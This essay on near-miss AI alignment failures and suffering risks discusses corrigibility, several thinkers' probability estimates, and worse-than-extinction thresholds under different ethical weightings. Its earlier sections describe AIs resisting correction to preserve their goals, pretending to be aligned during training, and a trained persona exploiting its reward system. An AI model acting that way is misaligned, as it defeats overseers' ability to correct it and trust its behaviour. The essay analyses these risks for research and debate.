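Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go further and make corrigibility an AI's only goal, he told Robert Wiblin in an interview. Earlier proposals gave an AI some useful goal, such as curing cancer, and tried to make it corrigible as well. A purely corrigible AI would have no vision of its own for the future, and so no flawed idea of happiness to spread. Harms still considers the strategy risky and would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence yet. The strategy would also leave all decisions to the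 people in charge of the AI, so it would not protect anyone if those people were cruel.

### Why an AI might resist

An AI can understand what its makers meant without caring about it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what parliament intended by a law and still help a client exploit its wording. A superintelligent AI with a flawed idea of happiness would probably know that people disagreed with it, but this would change its behaviour only if it cared about what people meant.

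The AI may also protect its goals. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, DiGiovanni explains an argument that goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An AI judges every plan by its present goals, so a plan in which someone changes those goals will usually score badly. This gives the AI a strong incentive to keep its goals stable in itself and in any successors. If it can also defeat rival AIs and prevent people from interfering, its goals could become locked in.

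Christiano answers that Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to an AI whose goals include doing what its overseers want, since the overseers want to be able to change it. Omohundro treated such AIs as an odd exception, but Christiano expects them to be the normal case and says they were easy to build even in 2017. So the argument shows only that an AI would resist correction if it had settled goals of its own and its developers had failed to make it corrigible.

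The Anthropic researcher describes how training might produce such an AI. Companies will want AIs that can carry out long projects in the real world, such as running a business. Training for these projects rewards an AI for gathering resources and influence, and enough of this training may produce an AI that steadily pursues long-term goals. Most AIs of this kind would have a reason to pretend to be aligned during training, so that their goals survive. Once an AI was pretending, more training on results wouldn't change its goals, because it would already be doing whatever earned a reward.

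At the beginning of 2024 the researcher put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this route at 20–25%, and the chance of one from training that accidentally brings out a malicious persona at 10–15%. Both figures cover any kind of misaligned AI, so neither is an estimate of suffering. In late 2025 the researcher still considered training on long projects the greatest concern, and thought developers hadn't yet done enough of it to run into the problem.

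Jennifer Kinne's *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (2026) describes evidence from other researchers at Anthropic that AIs may not have such steady goals. The researchers gave models the same problems many times and measured whether the mistakes were consistent or scattered. The mistakes became more scattered as the problems got harder. The researchers predict that AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but that they are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. An AI like that wouldn't be much good at protecting its goals or causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

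Kinne objects that the method works only on problems with a known right answer, so we can't learn much from it about open-ended work. A model could also make scattered mistakes while pursuing a steady goal, just as a chess player may blunder in a different way in each difficult position while always trying to win. The result is evidence against today's models being consistent schemers, but it is weaker evidence about a later model that a company has trained specifically to stick to long projects.

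Developers might still be able to create something like Christiano's basin on purpose. The Anthropic researcher wants to make "being an aligned model" a stable character that a model returns to when part of its training pushes it the wrong way. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on documents describing an AI character with a set of traits. When they then rewarded the model for only some of those traits, it picked up the others too. If good traits cluster like this, developers could train the ones that are easy to check, and the model would pick up others as well. But the character in the experiment was a flatterer that exploited its reward system, and in emergent misalignment, malicious traits cluster in much the same way.

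### Would people correct their own mistakes?

A perfectly corrigible AI would still depend on people to notice what was wrong, and they might be mistaken about what is good. A commenter on Barnes's post, *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, argued that most bad human values come from mistakes in reasoning about the world or about moral philosophy, and expected future reflection to correct them. Such mistakes have been corrected before. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain. They changed their practice when the evidence changed, without needing new values.

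Another participant asked why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't correct its values too, if bad values are objective mistakes. A third suggested in reply that people often share basic values and disagree about facts. A paperclip maximiser doesn't share those values, so learning more facts would only make it better at producing paperclips.

This answer also distinguishes two kinds of near miss. If an AI cares about suffering but wrongly believes that digital minds can't feel, reflection may solve the problem, since the AI would want to know the truth. If its goal contains the wrong definition of suffering, reflection won't help, because by that definition it has made no mistake. Another commenter wondered whether most *good* values might rest on mistakes too. For example, someone might be kind to animals because of a false belief about them and become less kind after learning the truth.

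The main reply to the optimist was that these mistakes aren't innocent, because people often hold moral and religious beliefs partly to show loyalty to a group or gain status in it. In the past, many went to church constantly and avoided sceptics and heretics, which made it harder for them to change their minds and showed others their commitment. If AI makes it possible to lock in beliefs permanently, people might compete to show their loyalty by asking their AIs to do so. Some may not want to improve their values at all, and others may want only what they see as improvement, such as a purer faith.

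Barnes sees cause for hope, since benevolent values have become more common, life has got better for most people, and AI could improve education and help people to reflect. But Barnes also warns that wide moral concern is recent and still patchy, and that AI may make persuasion and manipulation far more effective. Barnes also expects confusion about which AIs deserve moral concern. People may empathize with some that don't deserve it and feel no empathy for others that do. If people felt no empathy for the AIs that were suffering, they might feel no need to look for an error, however much suffering it caused.

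History suggests that people correct moral mistakes slowly, and often only under pressure from the victims or their allies. Digital minds that someone else designed might be unable to protest. Reflection therefore offers the most protection if people delay permanent decisions for a long time, and very little if they build their present beliefs into an AI that won't let them change it.

### Does survival keep the choice open?

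According to the *option-value argument*, which the Center's guide attributes to MacAskill, people who are unsure what matters most should first make sure that humanity survives, because extinction would rule out choosing later. Our descendants will know more than we do and can reflect for longer. If they conclude that preventing suffering matters most, they can decide not to settle space, or to settle it with extreme care.

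Gloor thinks this argument largely misses the point. In his 2018 essay on priorities for downside-focused views, he argues that if wise and modest altruists control the future, they will already have averted most bad outcomes. The danger lies in futures that pass a point of no return without compassionate people in control, because nobody there would use the option to prevent suffering, even though they should. The argument therefore relies on later generations to prevent suffering in the case where prevention is least needed.

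Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surviving civilisation has a 40% chance of ending up in careful hands and a 60% chance of ending up in careless or hostile ones. Suppose also that the careful futures would contain one unit of suffering and the others a hundred. The expected suffering is then

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 100 = 60.4 units.

Even if careful people eliminated all the suffering they could, the total would fall by only 0.4 units, or less than 1%. Raising the chance that careful people control the AI from 40% to 41% would reduce it by 0.99 units, more than twice as much.

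Gloor's objection applies well to a near miss if the AI has locked in its flawed values, because survivors may then understand exactly what went wrong but be unable to change it. If the AI is corrigible, they do have a way to change it, and the argument regains much of its force. DiGiovanni adds that even a human civilisation could lose its chance to correct errors by settling space before it has reflected for long enough, because its settlements might be too far apart to coordinate on anything, including preventing suffering.

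Gloor accepts that survival has some option value. Careful people would still have some risks to reduce, and they might learn something that changes which risks look most important. But he doesn't think this makes preventing extinction the top priority for someone who gives upside-focused views only a small chance of being right, such as 1–20%.

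## How do suffering-focused ethical views affect the estimates?

People's ethics can affect what they say about near misses in three ways. Their moral views determine which futures they count as worse than extinction, so two people with the same forecast can give different probabilities for a worse-than-extinction outcome. Their views also determine how small a probability they are willing to act on. Finally, their views may bias the forecast itself, which would be an estimation error, unlike the other two effects. People who care most about suffering may come to expect more of it, and people who hope for a magnificent future may come to expect less.

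### The main views

Let w be a view's exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Under classical utilitarianism, w is 1. Other views depart from this by different amounts.

- *Weak negative utilitarianism* counts both happiness and suffering but gives suffering more weight, so w might be 10 or 1,000.
- *Lexical negative utilitarianism* also counts both, but no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering. A milder version applies this only to severe suffering, so that happiness could make up for headaches but not for torture.
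- *The asymmetry* concerns the creation of new lives. It is bad to create a miserable life, but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

Gloor points out that someone can accept the asymmetry and still strongly oppose extinction, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. The asymmetry doesn't rank suffering above the happiness of existing people.

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that two fairly modest premises imply a lexical view, on which some population of terrible lives outweighs any number of happy lives. The first premise is that some population of terrible lives is worse than any number of mildly bad ones. The second is that adding happy lives makes the world worse if enough mildly bad lives are added with them. So for any number of happy lives, some number of mildly bad lives outweighs them, and the terrible lives are worse than all those mildly bad lives.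 Classical utilitarians would reject the first premise, because they hold that enough mild misery is worse than any fixed amount of agony.

Most people seem to give suffering some extra weight. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) found that 4,374 lay people thought, on average, that happy people must outnumber unhappy ones to outweigh them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey of 99 people, about 45% of whom said that no number of extra happy years in their own lives would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering. That sounds like a lexical view, but the sample was small, and people may judge a trade within their own life differently from a trade between strangers.

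An exchange rate between suffering and happiness is hard to interpret without knowing what it compares. Someone may say that a day of torture outweighs 100 days of pleasure because they give suffering more moral weight, or because the torture is more intense than any pleasure they can imagine. In the second case, they might accept a rate of 1 for future minds that could feel pleasure as intense as that torture. Gloor thinks the most relevant comparison for the long-term future is between the best possible happiness and the worst possible suffering. Since presumably nobody has experienced either, he thinks there is good reason to be uncertain about how they compare.

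### Which futures are worse than extinction?

Gloor imagines a future with an astronomical population in which 99% are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. If the happiness and suffering are equally intense, the value per person is

0.99 − 0.01w.

At an exchange rate of 1, the future's net value is 0.98, so it is clearly good. At 100 the value is −0.01, about as good as extinction, and at 1,000 it is −9.01. If the unhappy 1% suffer ten times as intensely as the others are happy, the future is about as good as extinction at a rate of about 10. The future contains an s-risk in all of these cases.

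More generally, if a share f of the population suffers and everyone else is equally happy, the future is worse than extinction when f is above 1/(1 + w). Here is an invented forecast in which the population is always large and only f varies:

- a 50% chance that 0.2% of minds suffer;
- a 30% chance that 2% suffer;
- a 15% chance that 20% suffer;
- a 5% chance that 60% suffer.

| Exchange rate | Share of suffering minds that makes a future worse than extinction | Probability of a worse-than-extinction outcome |
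|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 50% | 5% |
| 10 | Over 9.1% | 20% |
| 100 | Over 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Over 0.1% | 100% |

Four people could therefore answer 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% while agreeing on all the facts. The choice of ethical weighting can also change conclusions about the present. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* takes the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and applies the asymmetric weighting that Caviola and colleagues found, which makes the total for the world negative.

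Knutsson (2022) reaches a pessimistic conclusion about the future mainly by counting more things as bad. He holds that harming others, exposing them to risk and failing to be pained by their misery are bad in themselves, apart from the suffering they cause. He expects such behaviour to be common wherever life spreads. Someone could agree with him about how future beings will behave and still think their lives will be good.

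The classification matters more for some near misses than for others. On nearly every moral view, the future in Tomasik's SignFlip example, where an AI maximises the opposite of human values, would be worse than extinction. In MisconfiguredMinds, some minds might be severely depressed and others fairly content, so whether that future is worse than extinction could depend on the exchange rate between happiness and suffering, and on what counts as a neutral life. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) describes an unaligned AI that fills the universe with minds whose only pleasures are on the level of "muzak and potatoes" and only suffering is something like boredom. A slight change in what counts as a neutral life would turn that future from good to bad.

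### How small a probability matters?

Suppose that alignment work moves a little probability from extinction to survival. Extinction has a value of zero. Survival leads either to a utopia worth 1 or, with probability q, to a dystopia that is just as large and contains suffering as intense as the utopia's happiness. The expected value of survival is then

(1 − q) − qw,

which is zero when

q = 1/(1 + w).

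The work does good on balance if q is below this threshold and harm if q is above it. The threshold is 50% at an exchange rate of 1, about 1% at 100 and about 0.1% at 1,000. On a lexical view the threshold is zero, so any chance of the dystopia means the work does harm on balance. MacAskill would give suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of happiness, which implies a threshold between about 9% and 20%.

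These thresholds can be compared with Gloor's cut-off between upside-focused and downside-focused views, which he places at an exchange rate of very roughly 100, or perhaps 1,000 to be conservative, for extreme suffering against optimised happiness. The cut-off marks the point at which preventing bad futures becomes the top priority. That also depends on how much people can do about each kind of future, so the cut-off does not imply that Gloor puts the chance of dystopia between 0.1% and 1%. Someone whose view reaches that point can still count survival as good.

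The formula also leaves out mediocre futures. Suppose most futures are worth about as much as extinction and a utopia has a probability of only 2.4%, which is roughly what Gloor's 40-to-1 estimate implies if humanity settles space. At an exchange rate of 100, a dystopia with a probability of 0.024% would cancel out the utopia's value. This is too pessimistic if many of the mediocre futures contain a lot of happiness, as Gloor expects. But the utopia may also be flawed. If the best achievable future is the one in which 1% suffer greatly, then at an exchange rate of 100, survival is no better than extinction, even with no chance of a dystopia.

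If the dystopia contained only a tenth as much suffering, the threshold at an exchange rate of 100 would rise from 1% to about 9%. Most near misses other than reversed goals would presumably involve far less suffering than the full-scale dystopia in the formula. Counting the deaths of people alive today would also raise the threshold, especially for someone who accepts the asymmetry.

Some views have a low exchange rate on a small scale and a very high one on a cosmic scale. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the view that there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad it can be. Once people have filled a few star systems with happy lives, more such lives add very little, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the one before. In one of their illustrations, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good,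 which gives a threshold of about 0.01% in the formula above. Someone who does not think of themselves as suffering-focused could hold such a view. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that it may favour extinction.

Caution about risk can have a similar effect even at an exchange rate of 1. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that we should give worst cases more weight than an ordinary expected-value calculation does. For example, if someone squares the probability of the better outcome, the value of survival becomes −1 + 2(1 − q)², and the threshold falls from 50% to about 29%.

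Suffering-focused views also change what follows from ignorance about the future. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that we may know so little about the distant future that we should treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely. The future's expected value would then be zero, and preventing extinction would be worth far less than many people think. In Kruus's model, if we expect 10²⁴ future lives, raising the probability of a good future from 50% to 50.00000001% restores an astronomical value. But the zero depends on weighing happiness and suffering equally. At an exchange rate of 100, equal chances of the utopia and the dystopia have an expected value of 0.5 − 50 = −49.5, so survival would look very bad.

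### What if unaligned AI also causes suffering?

So far, the alternative to survival has been an empty universe, but an AI with unrelated values might fill it with suffering minds. Let s be the suffering it causes on average, as a share of the suffering in the dystopia. The value of failure is now −sw instead of zero, and the threshold becomes

q = (1 + sw)/(1 + w).

| Exchange rate | Threshold if s = 0 | Threshold if s = 1% | Threshold if s = 10% |
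|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Unlimited (lexical) | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Suffering caused by unaligned AI makes little difference for classical utilitarians, but it matters much more for people who put suffering first. When w is very large, the threshold is almost equal to s, so all that matters is whether aligned and nearly aligned AIs together would cause more suffering than unaligned ones. A lexical view can therefore support alignment work even if it would oppose any work that only prevents extinction. This is also why Gloor thinks downside-focused people have more reason to support AI alignment than to prevent other causes of extinction.

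The formula includes only the suffering that an unaligned AI causes. Gloor expects such an AI to create a great deal of happiness as well, and including it would lower the thresholds, mostly for people with a low exchange rate.

### Tomasik's one-in-a-million calculation

Instead of asking whether alignment work is good, we can ask whether it is good to make an AI care about suffering. Let m be the amount of suffering the future would contain by default, as a share of the physical maximum, and p the probability that the AI's goal is reversed. In the near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik's invented figure for m is a millionth. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most m, while a reversed one might add 1 − m. The expected benefit equals the expected harm when

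(1 − p)m = p(1 − m),

which gives p = m. If m is one in a million, a reversal risk above one in a million makes the AI's opposition to suffering harmful on balance. The threshold formula gives the same answer if s is one in a million and w is unlimited.

The result arises because there is far less suffering than there could be. Happiness is also rare, so an AI that was supposed to maximise happiness but minimised it instead could destroy only the small amount that would otherwise have existed. Tomasik notes that a "positive utilitarian", who counts happiness and ignores suffering, would therefore have little to fear from a sign flip.

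Someone who values happiness as well as the absence of suffering can accept a much higher reversal risk, because a correctly aligned AI could also create a utopia. If 100 units of happiness offset one unit of suffering, the threshold is about 1%. That is 10,000 times higher than Tomasik's one-in-a-million threshold, which applies only to views that give happiness almost no weight.

Tomasik's threshold also depends on an invented estimate of how much suffering to expect by default. The 2020 estimate of 1 in 30,000 for a catastrophe caused by a sign error is over 30 times higher than his threshold of 1 in a million. But if the future would by default contain a thousandth of the maximum possible suffering instead of a millionth, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000, and the 2020 estimate would fall well below it. Nobody knows the default amount to within a factor of a thousand. An AI with reversed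 goals might also cause far less than the maximum, which would raise the threshold further.

Tomasik is undecided about whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects it is quite positive among people who can study questions like this one, and that wider concern in society helps produce such researchers. He is less sure that people should try to write that concern explicitly into an AI's goals. So even if the calculation is right, it is a reason for caution in designing an AI, not for caring less about suffering.

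### Do moral views bias the probabilities?

Researchers could directly test whether people's values are related to their forecasts by asking the same people for their exchange rates between happiness and suffering and for their estimates of how likely various futures are. The large surveys of AI researchers covered probabilities, and Caviola and colleagues asked about values, so neither can show whether such a relationship exists.

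Suffering-focused ethical views sometimes affect the estimates in published debates. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, a 2018 article by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, makes an optimistic case for humanity's survival but acknowledges that future people might have terrible lives they can't escape. DiGiovanni, who now works on s-risks, wrote a rebuttal that disputed both the article's ethical premises and its predictions. The ethical and predictive questions are separate, so it is a little suspicious when someone's answers to both support the same conclusion.

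But there are exceptions. Anthis gives a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering equal weight and is still pessimistic. He scored many arguments about human expansion into space and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. Althaus and Gloor put much more weight on suffering, yet they expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering. Gloor also thinks that classical utilitarians who are optimistic about the future are right to be, given their values. These concessions are some evidence against strong bias, because they make suffering-focused work harder to argue for.

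Even if s-risk researchers do give higher probabilities than other people, bias need not be the reason. Suppose half of all people think an s-risk has a 1% chance and half think 10%. Suppose also that half have an exchange rate of 10 and half a rate of 100, and that values and forecasts are unrelated. People take up s-risk research only if their probability multiplied by their exchange rate is at least 1. Everyone with a rate of 100 qualifies, but only the more pessimistic half of those with a rate of 10 do. The average estimate among researchers is then

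(10% + 1% + 10%)/3 = 7%,

compared with 5.5% in the whole population. Nobody's values have affected their forecast. The effect comes entirely from who chooses to do the research, and it would also make people who work on preventing extinction more optimistic than average. We should therefore be wary of treating either group's average as the view of experts in general.

Motivated reasoning could bias the estimates in either direction. Anthis thinks that optimism is the greater danger among effective altruists, because extreme suffering is unpleasant to think about, saving humanity from extinction is more heroic than preventing a dystopia, and the movement had already spent over a decade on extinction risks. Among the effective altruists he had talked to about this who focus on the long-term future, he guesses that over 90% had never considered whether that future would be good. Kruus also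 suspects that optimism and motivated reasoning lead people to underestimate s-risks. Anthis accepts that groups where predicting doom is fashionable can have the opposite bias. People who have devoted their careers to preventing s-risks also have a reason to want those risks to be real, although those with a very high exchange rate don't need to exaggerate the probability, because even a small one would justify their work.

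It isn't always clear what counts as a bias. Anthis suggests that evolution may have made us care about suffering more than we should, or that we may react strongly to suffering because it really is more common or more intense than happiness. To correct for his own pessimism, Gloor moved his estimate of a near-ideal future towards those of more optimistic people. This helps if everyone's errors are independent, but not if the optimists around him are biased too.

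Gloor doubts that disagreements about priorities often depend on the probabilities. The thresholds support his view when exchange rates are far apart. If extinction is the only alternative and the chance of a full-scale dystopia is between 1% and 40%, people with rates of 1 and 1,000 will reach opposite conclusions about survival, and better forecasts won't change that. But for someone with a rate of 100, the conclusion depends on whether the chance is 0.3% or 3%. And if unaligned AI would also cause a lot of suffering, even someone with a lexical view needs to estimate which kind of AI would cause more. Probabilities may therefore matter more for near misses than Gloor suggests.

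### Moral uncertainty and cooperation

Many people aren't confident about any exchange rate. If they average the rates they find plausible, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of whether to hold the value of happiness or the badness of suffering fixed. Suppose someone is evenly split between rates of 1 and 1,000. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, a unit of suffering counts for 1 or 1,000, so the average rate is about 500 and the threshold is 0.2%. If a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views, a unit of happiness counts for 1 or 0.001. That averages to about 0.5, so the rate is about 2 and the threshold is about 33%.

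Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same problem in a more complicated case. They compare two strategies:

- a cautious one, with a 90% chance of a pleasant civilisation confined to our solar system, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction;
- an ambitious one, with a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

Forethought divides its confidence between three versions of utilitarianism, one of which limits how good the future can be but not how bad. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is set to be the same on all three views, the cautious strategy is much better than the ambitious one, which is far worse than extinction. If the views are instead compared in pairs and matched wherever their valuations seem to coincide, the ambitious strategy is much better. A third method, which adjusts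 each view so that its valuations vary equally widely, slightly favours caution. Forethought draws no firm conclusion about which method is right.

Gloor gives more weight to a *moral parliament*, in which each moral view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its plausibility, and the delegates bargain over what to do. This keeps one view from dominating merely because it implies higher stakes. The delegates would probably agree on measures that greatly advance the goals of some views without setting back the goals of any other.

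The Center on Long-Term Risk guide makes a similar case for reducing s-risks. Moral views differ on what makes a future good, but severe suffering is bad under most of them. Preventing it could therefore be the best choice for someone unsure which view is right, even if it isn't the top priority under the view they find most plausible. The option-value argument is a competing reason to prevent extinction first.

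Support in such a parliament would differ greatly between ways of preventing a near miss. A safeguard that makes a reversed goal less likely without making extinction more likely lowers q and changes nothing else, so it is an improvement at any exchange rate. Opposing all alignment research might also prevent near misses, but only people with a high exchange rate and a particular forecast could support it. Gloor makes the same distinction about a future that is wonderful except for a minority who suffer from some problem. Nearly everyone would want to solve that problem, but hardly anyone would want to prevent the whole future to avoid it.

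People can also waste their efforts by working against each other. In the guide's example, one group wants to prevent suffering and lobbies governments against space exploration, another wants to build a great civilisation and lobbies for it, and their efforts cancel out. Both would do better to agree on a way of exploring space that takes more care to prevent suffering. Gloor adds that people with the same values can also come into conflict. Two people may both think that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but one is optimistic about the future and the other has become pessimistic after reading new arguments. Gloor thinks that even if they can't settle the disagreement by talking, it would be a mistake for either to sabotage the other's work.
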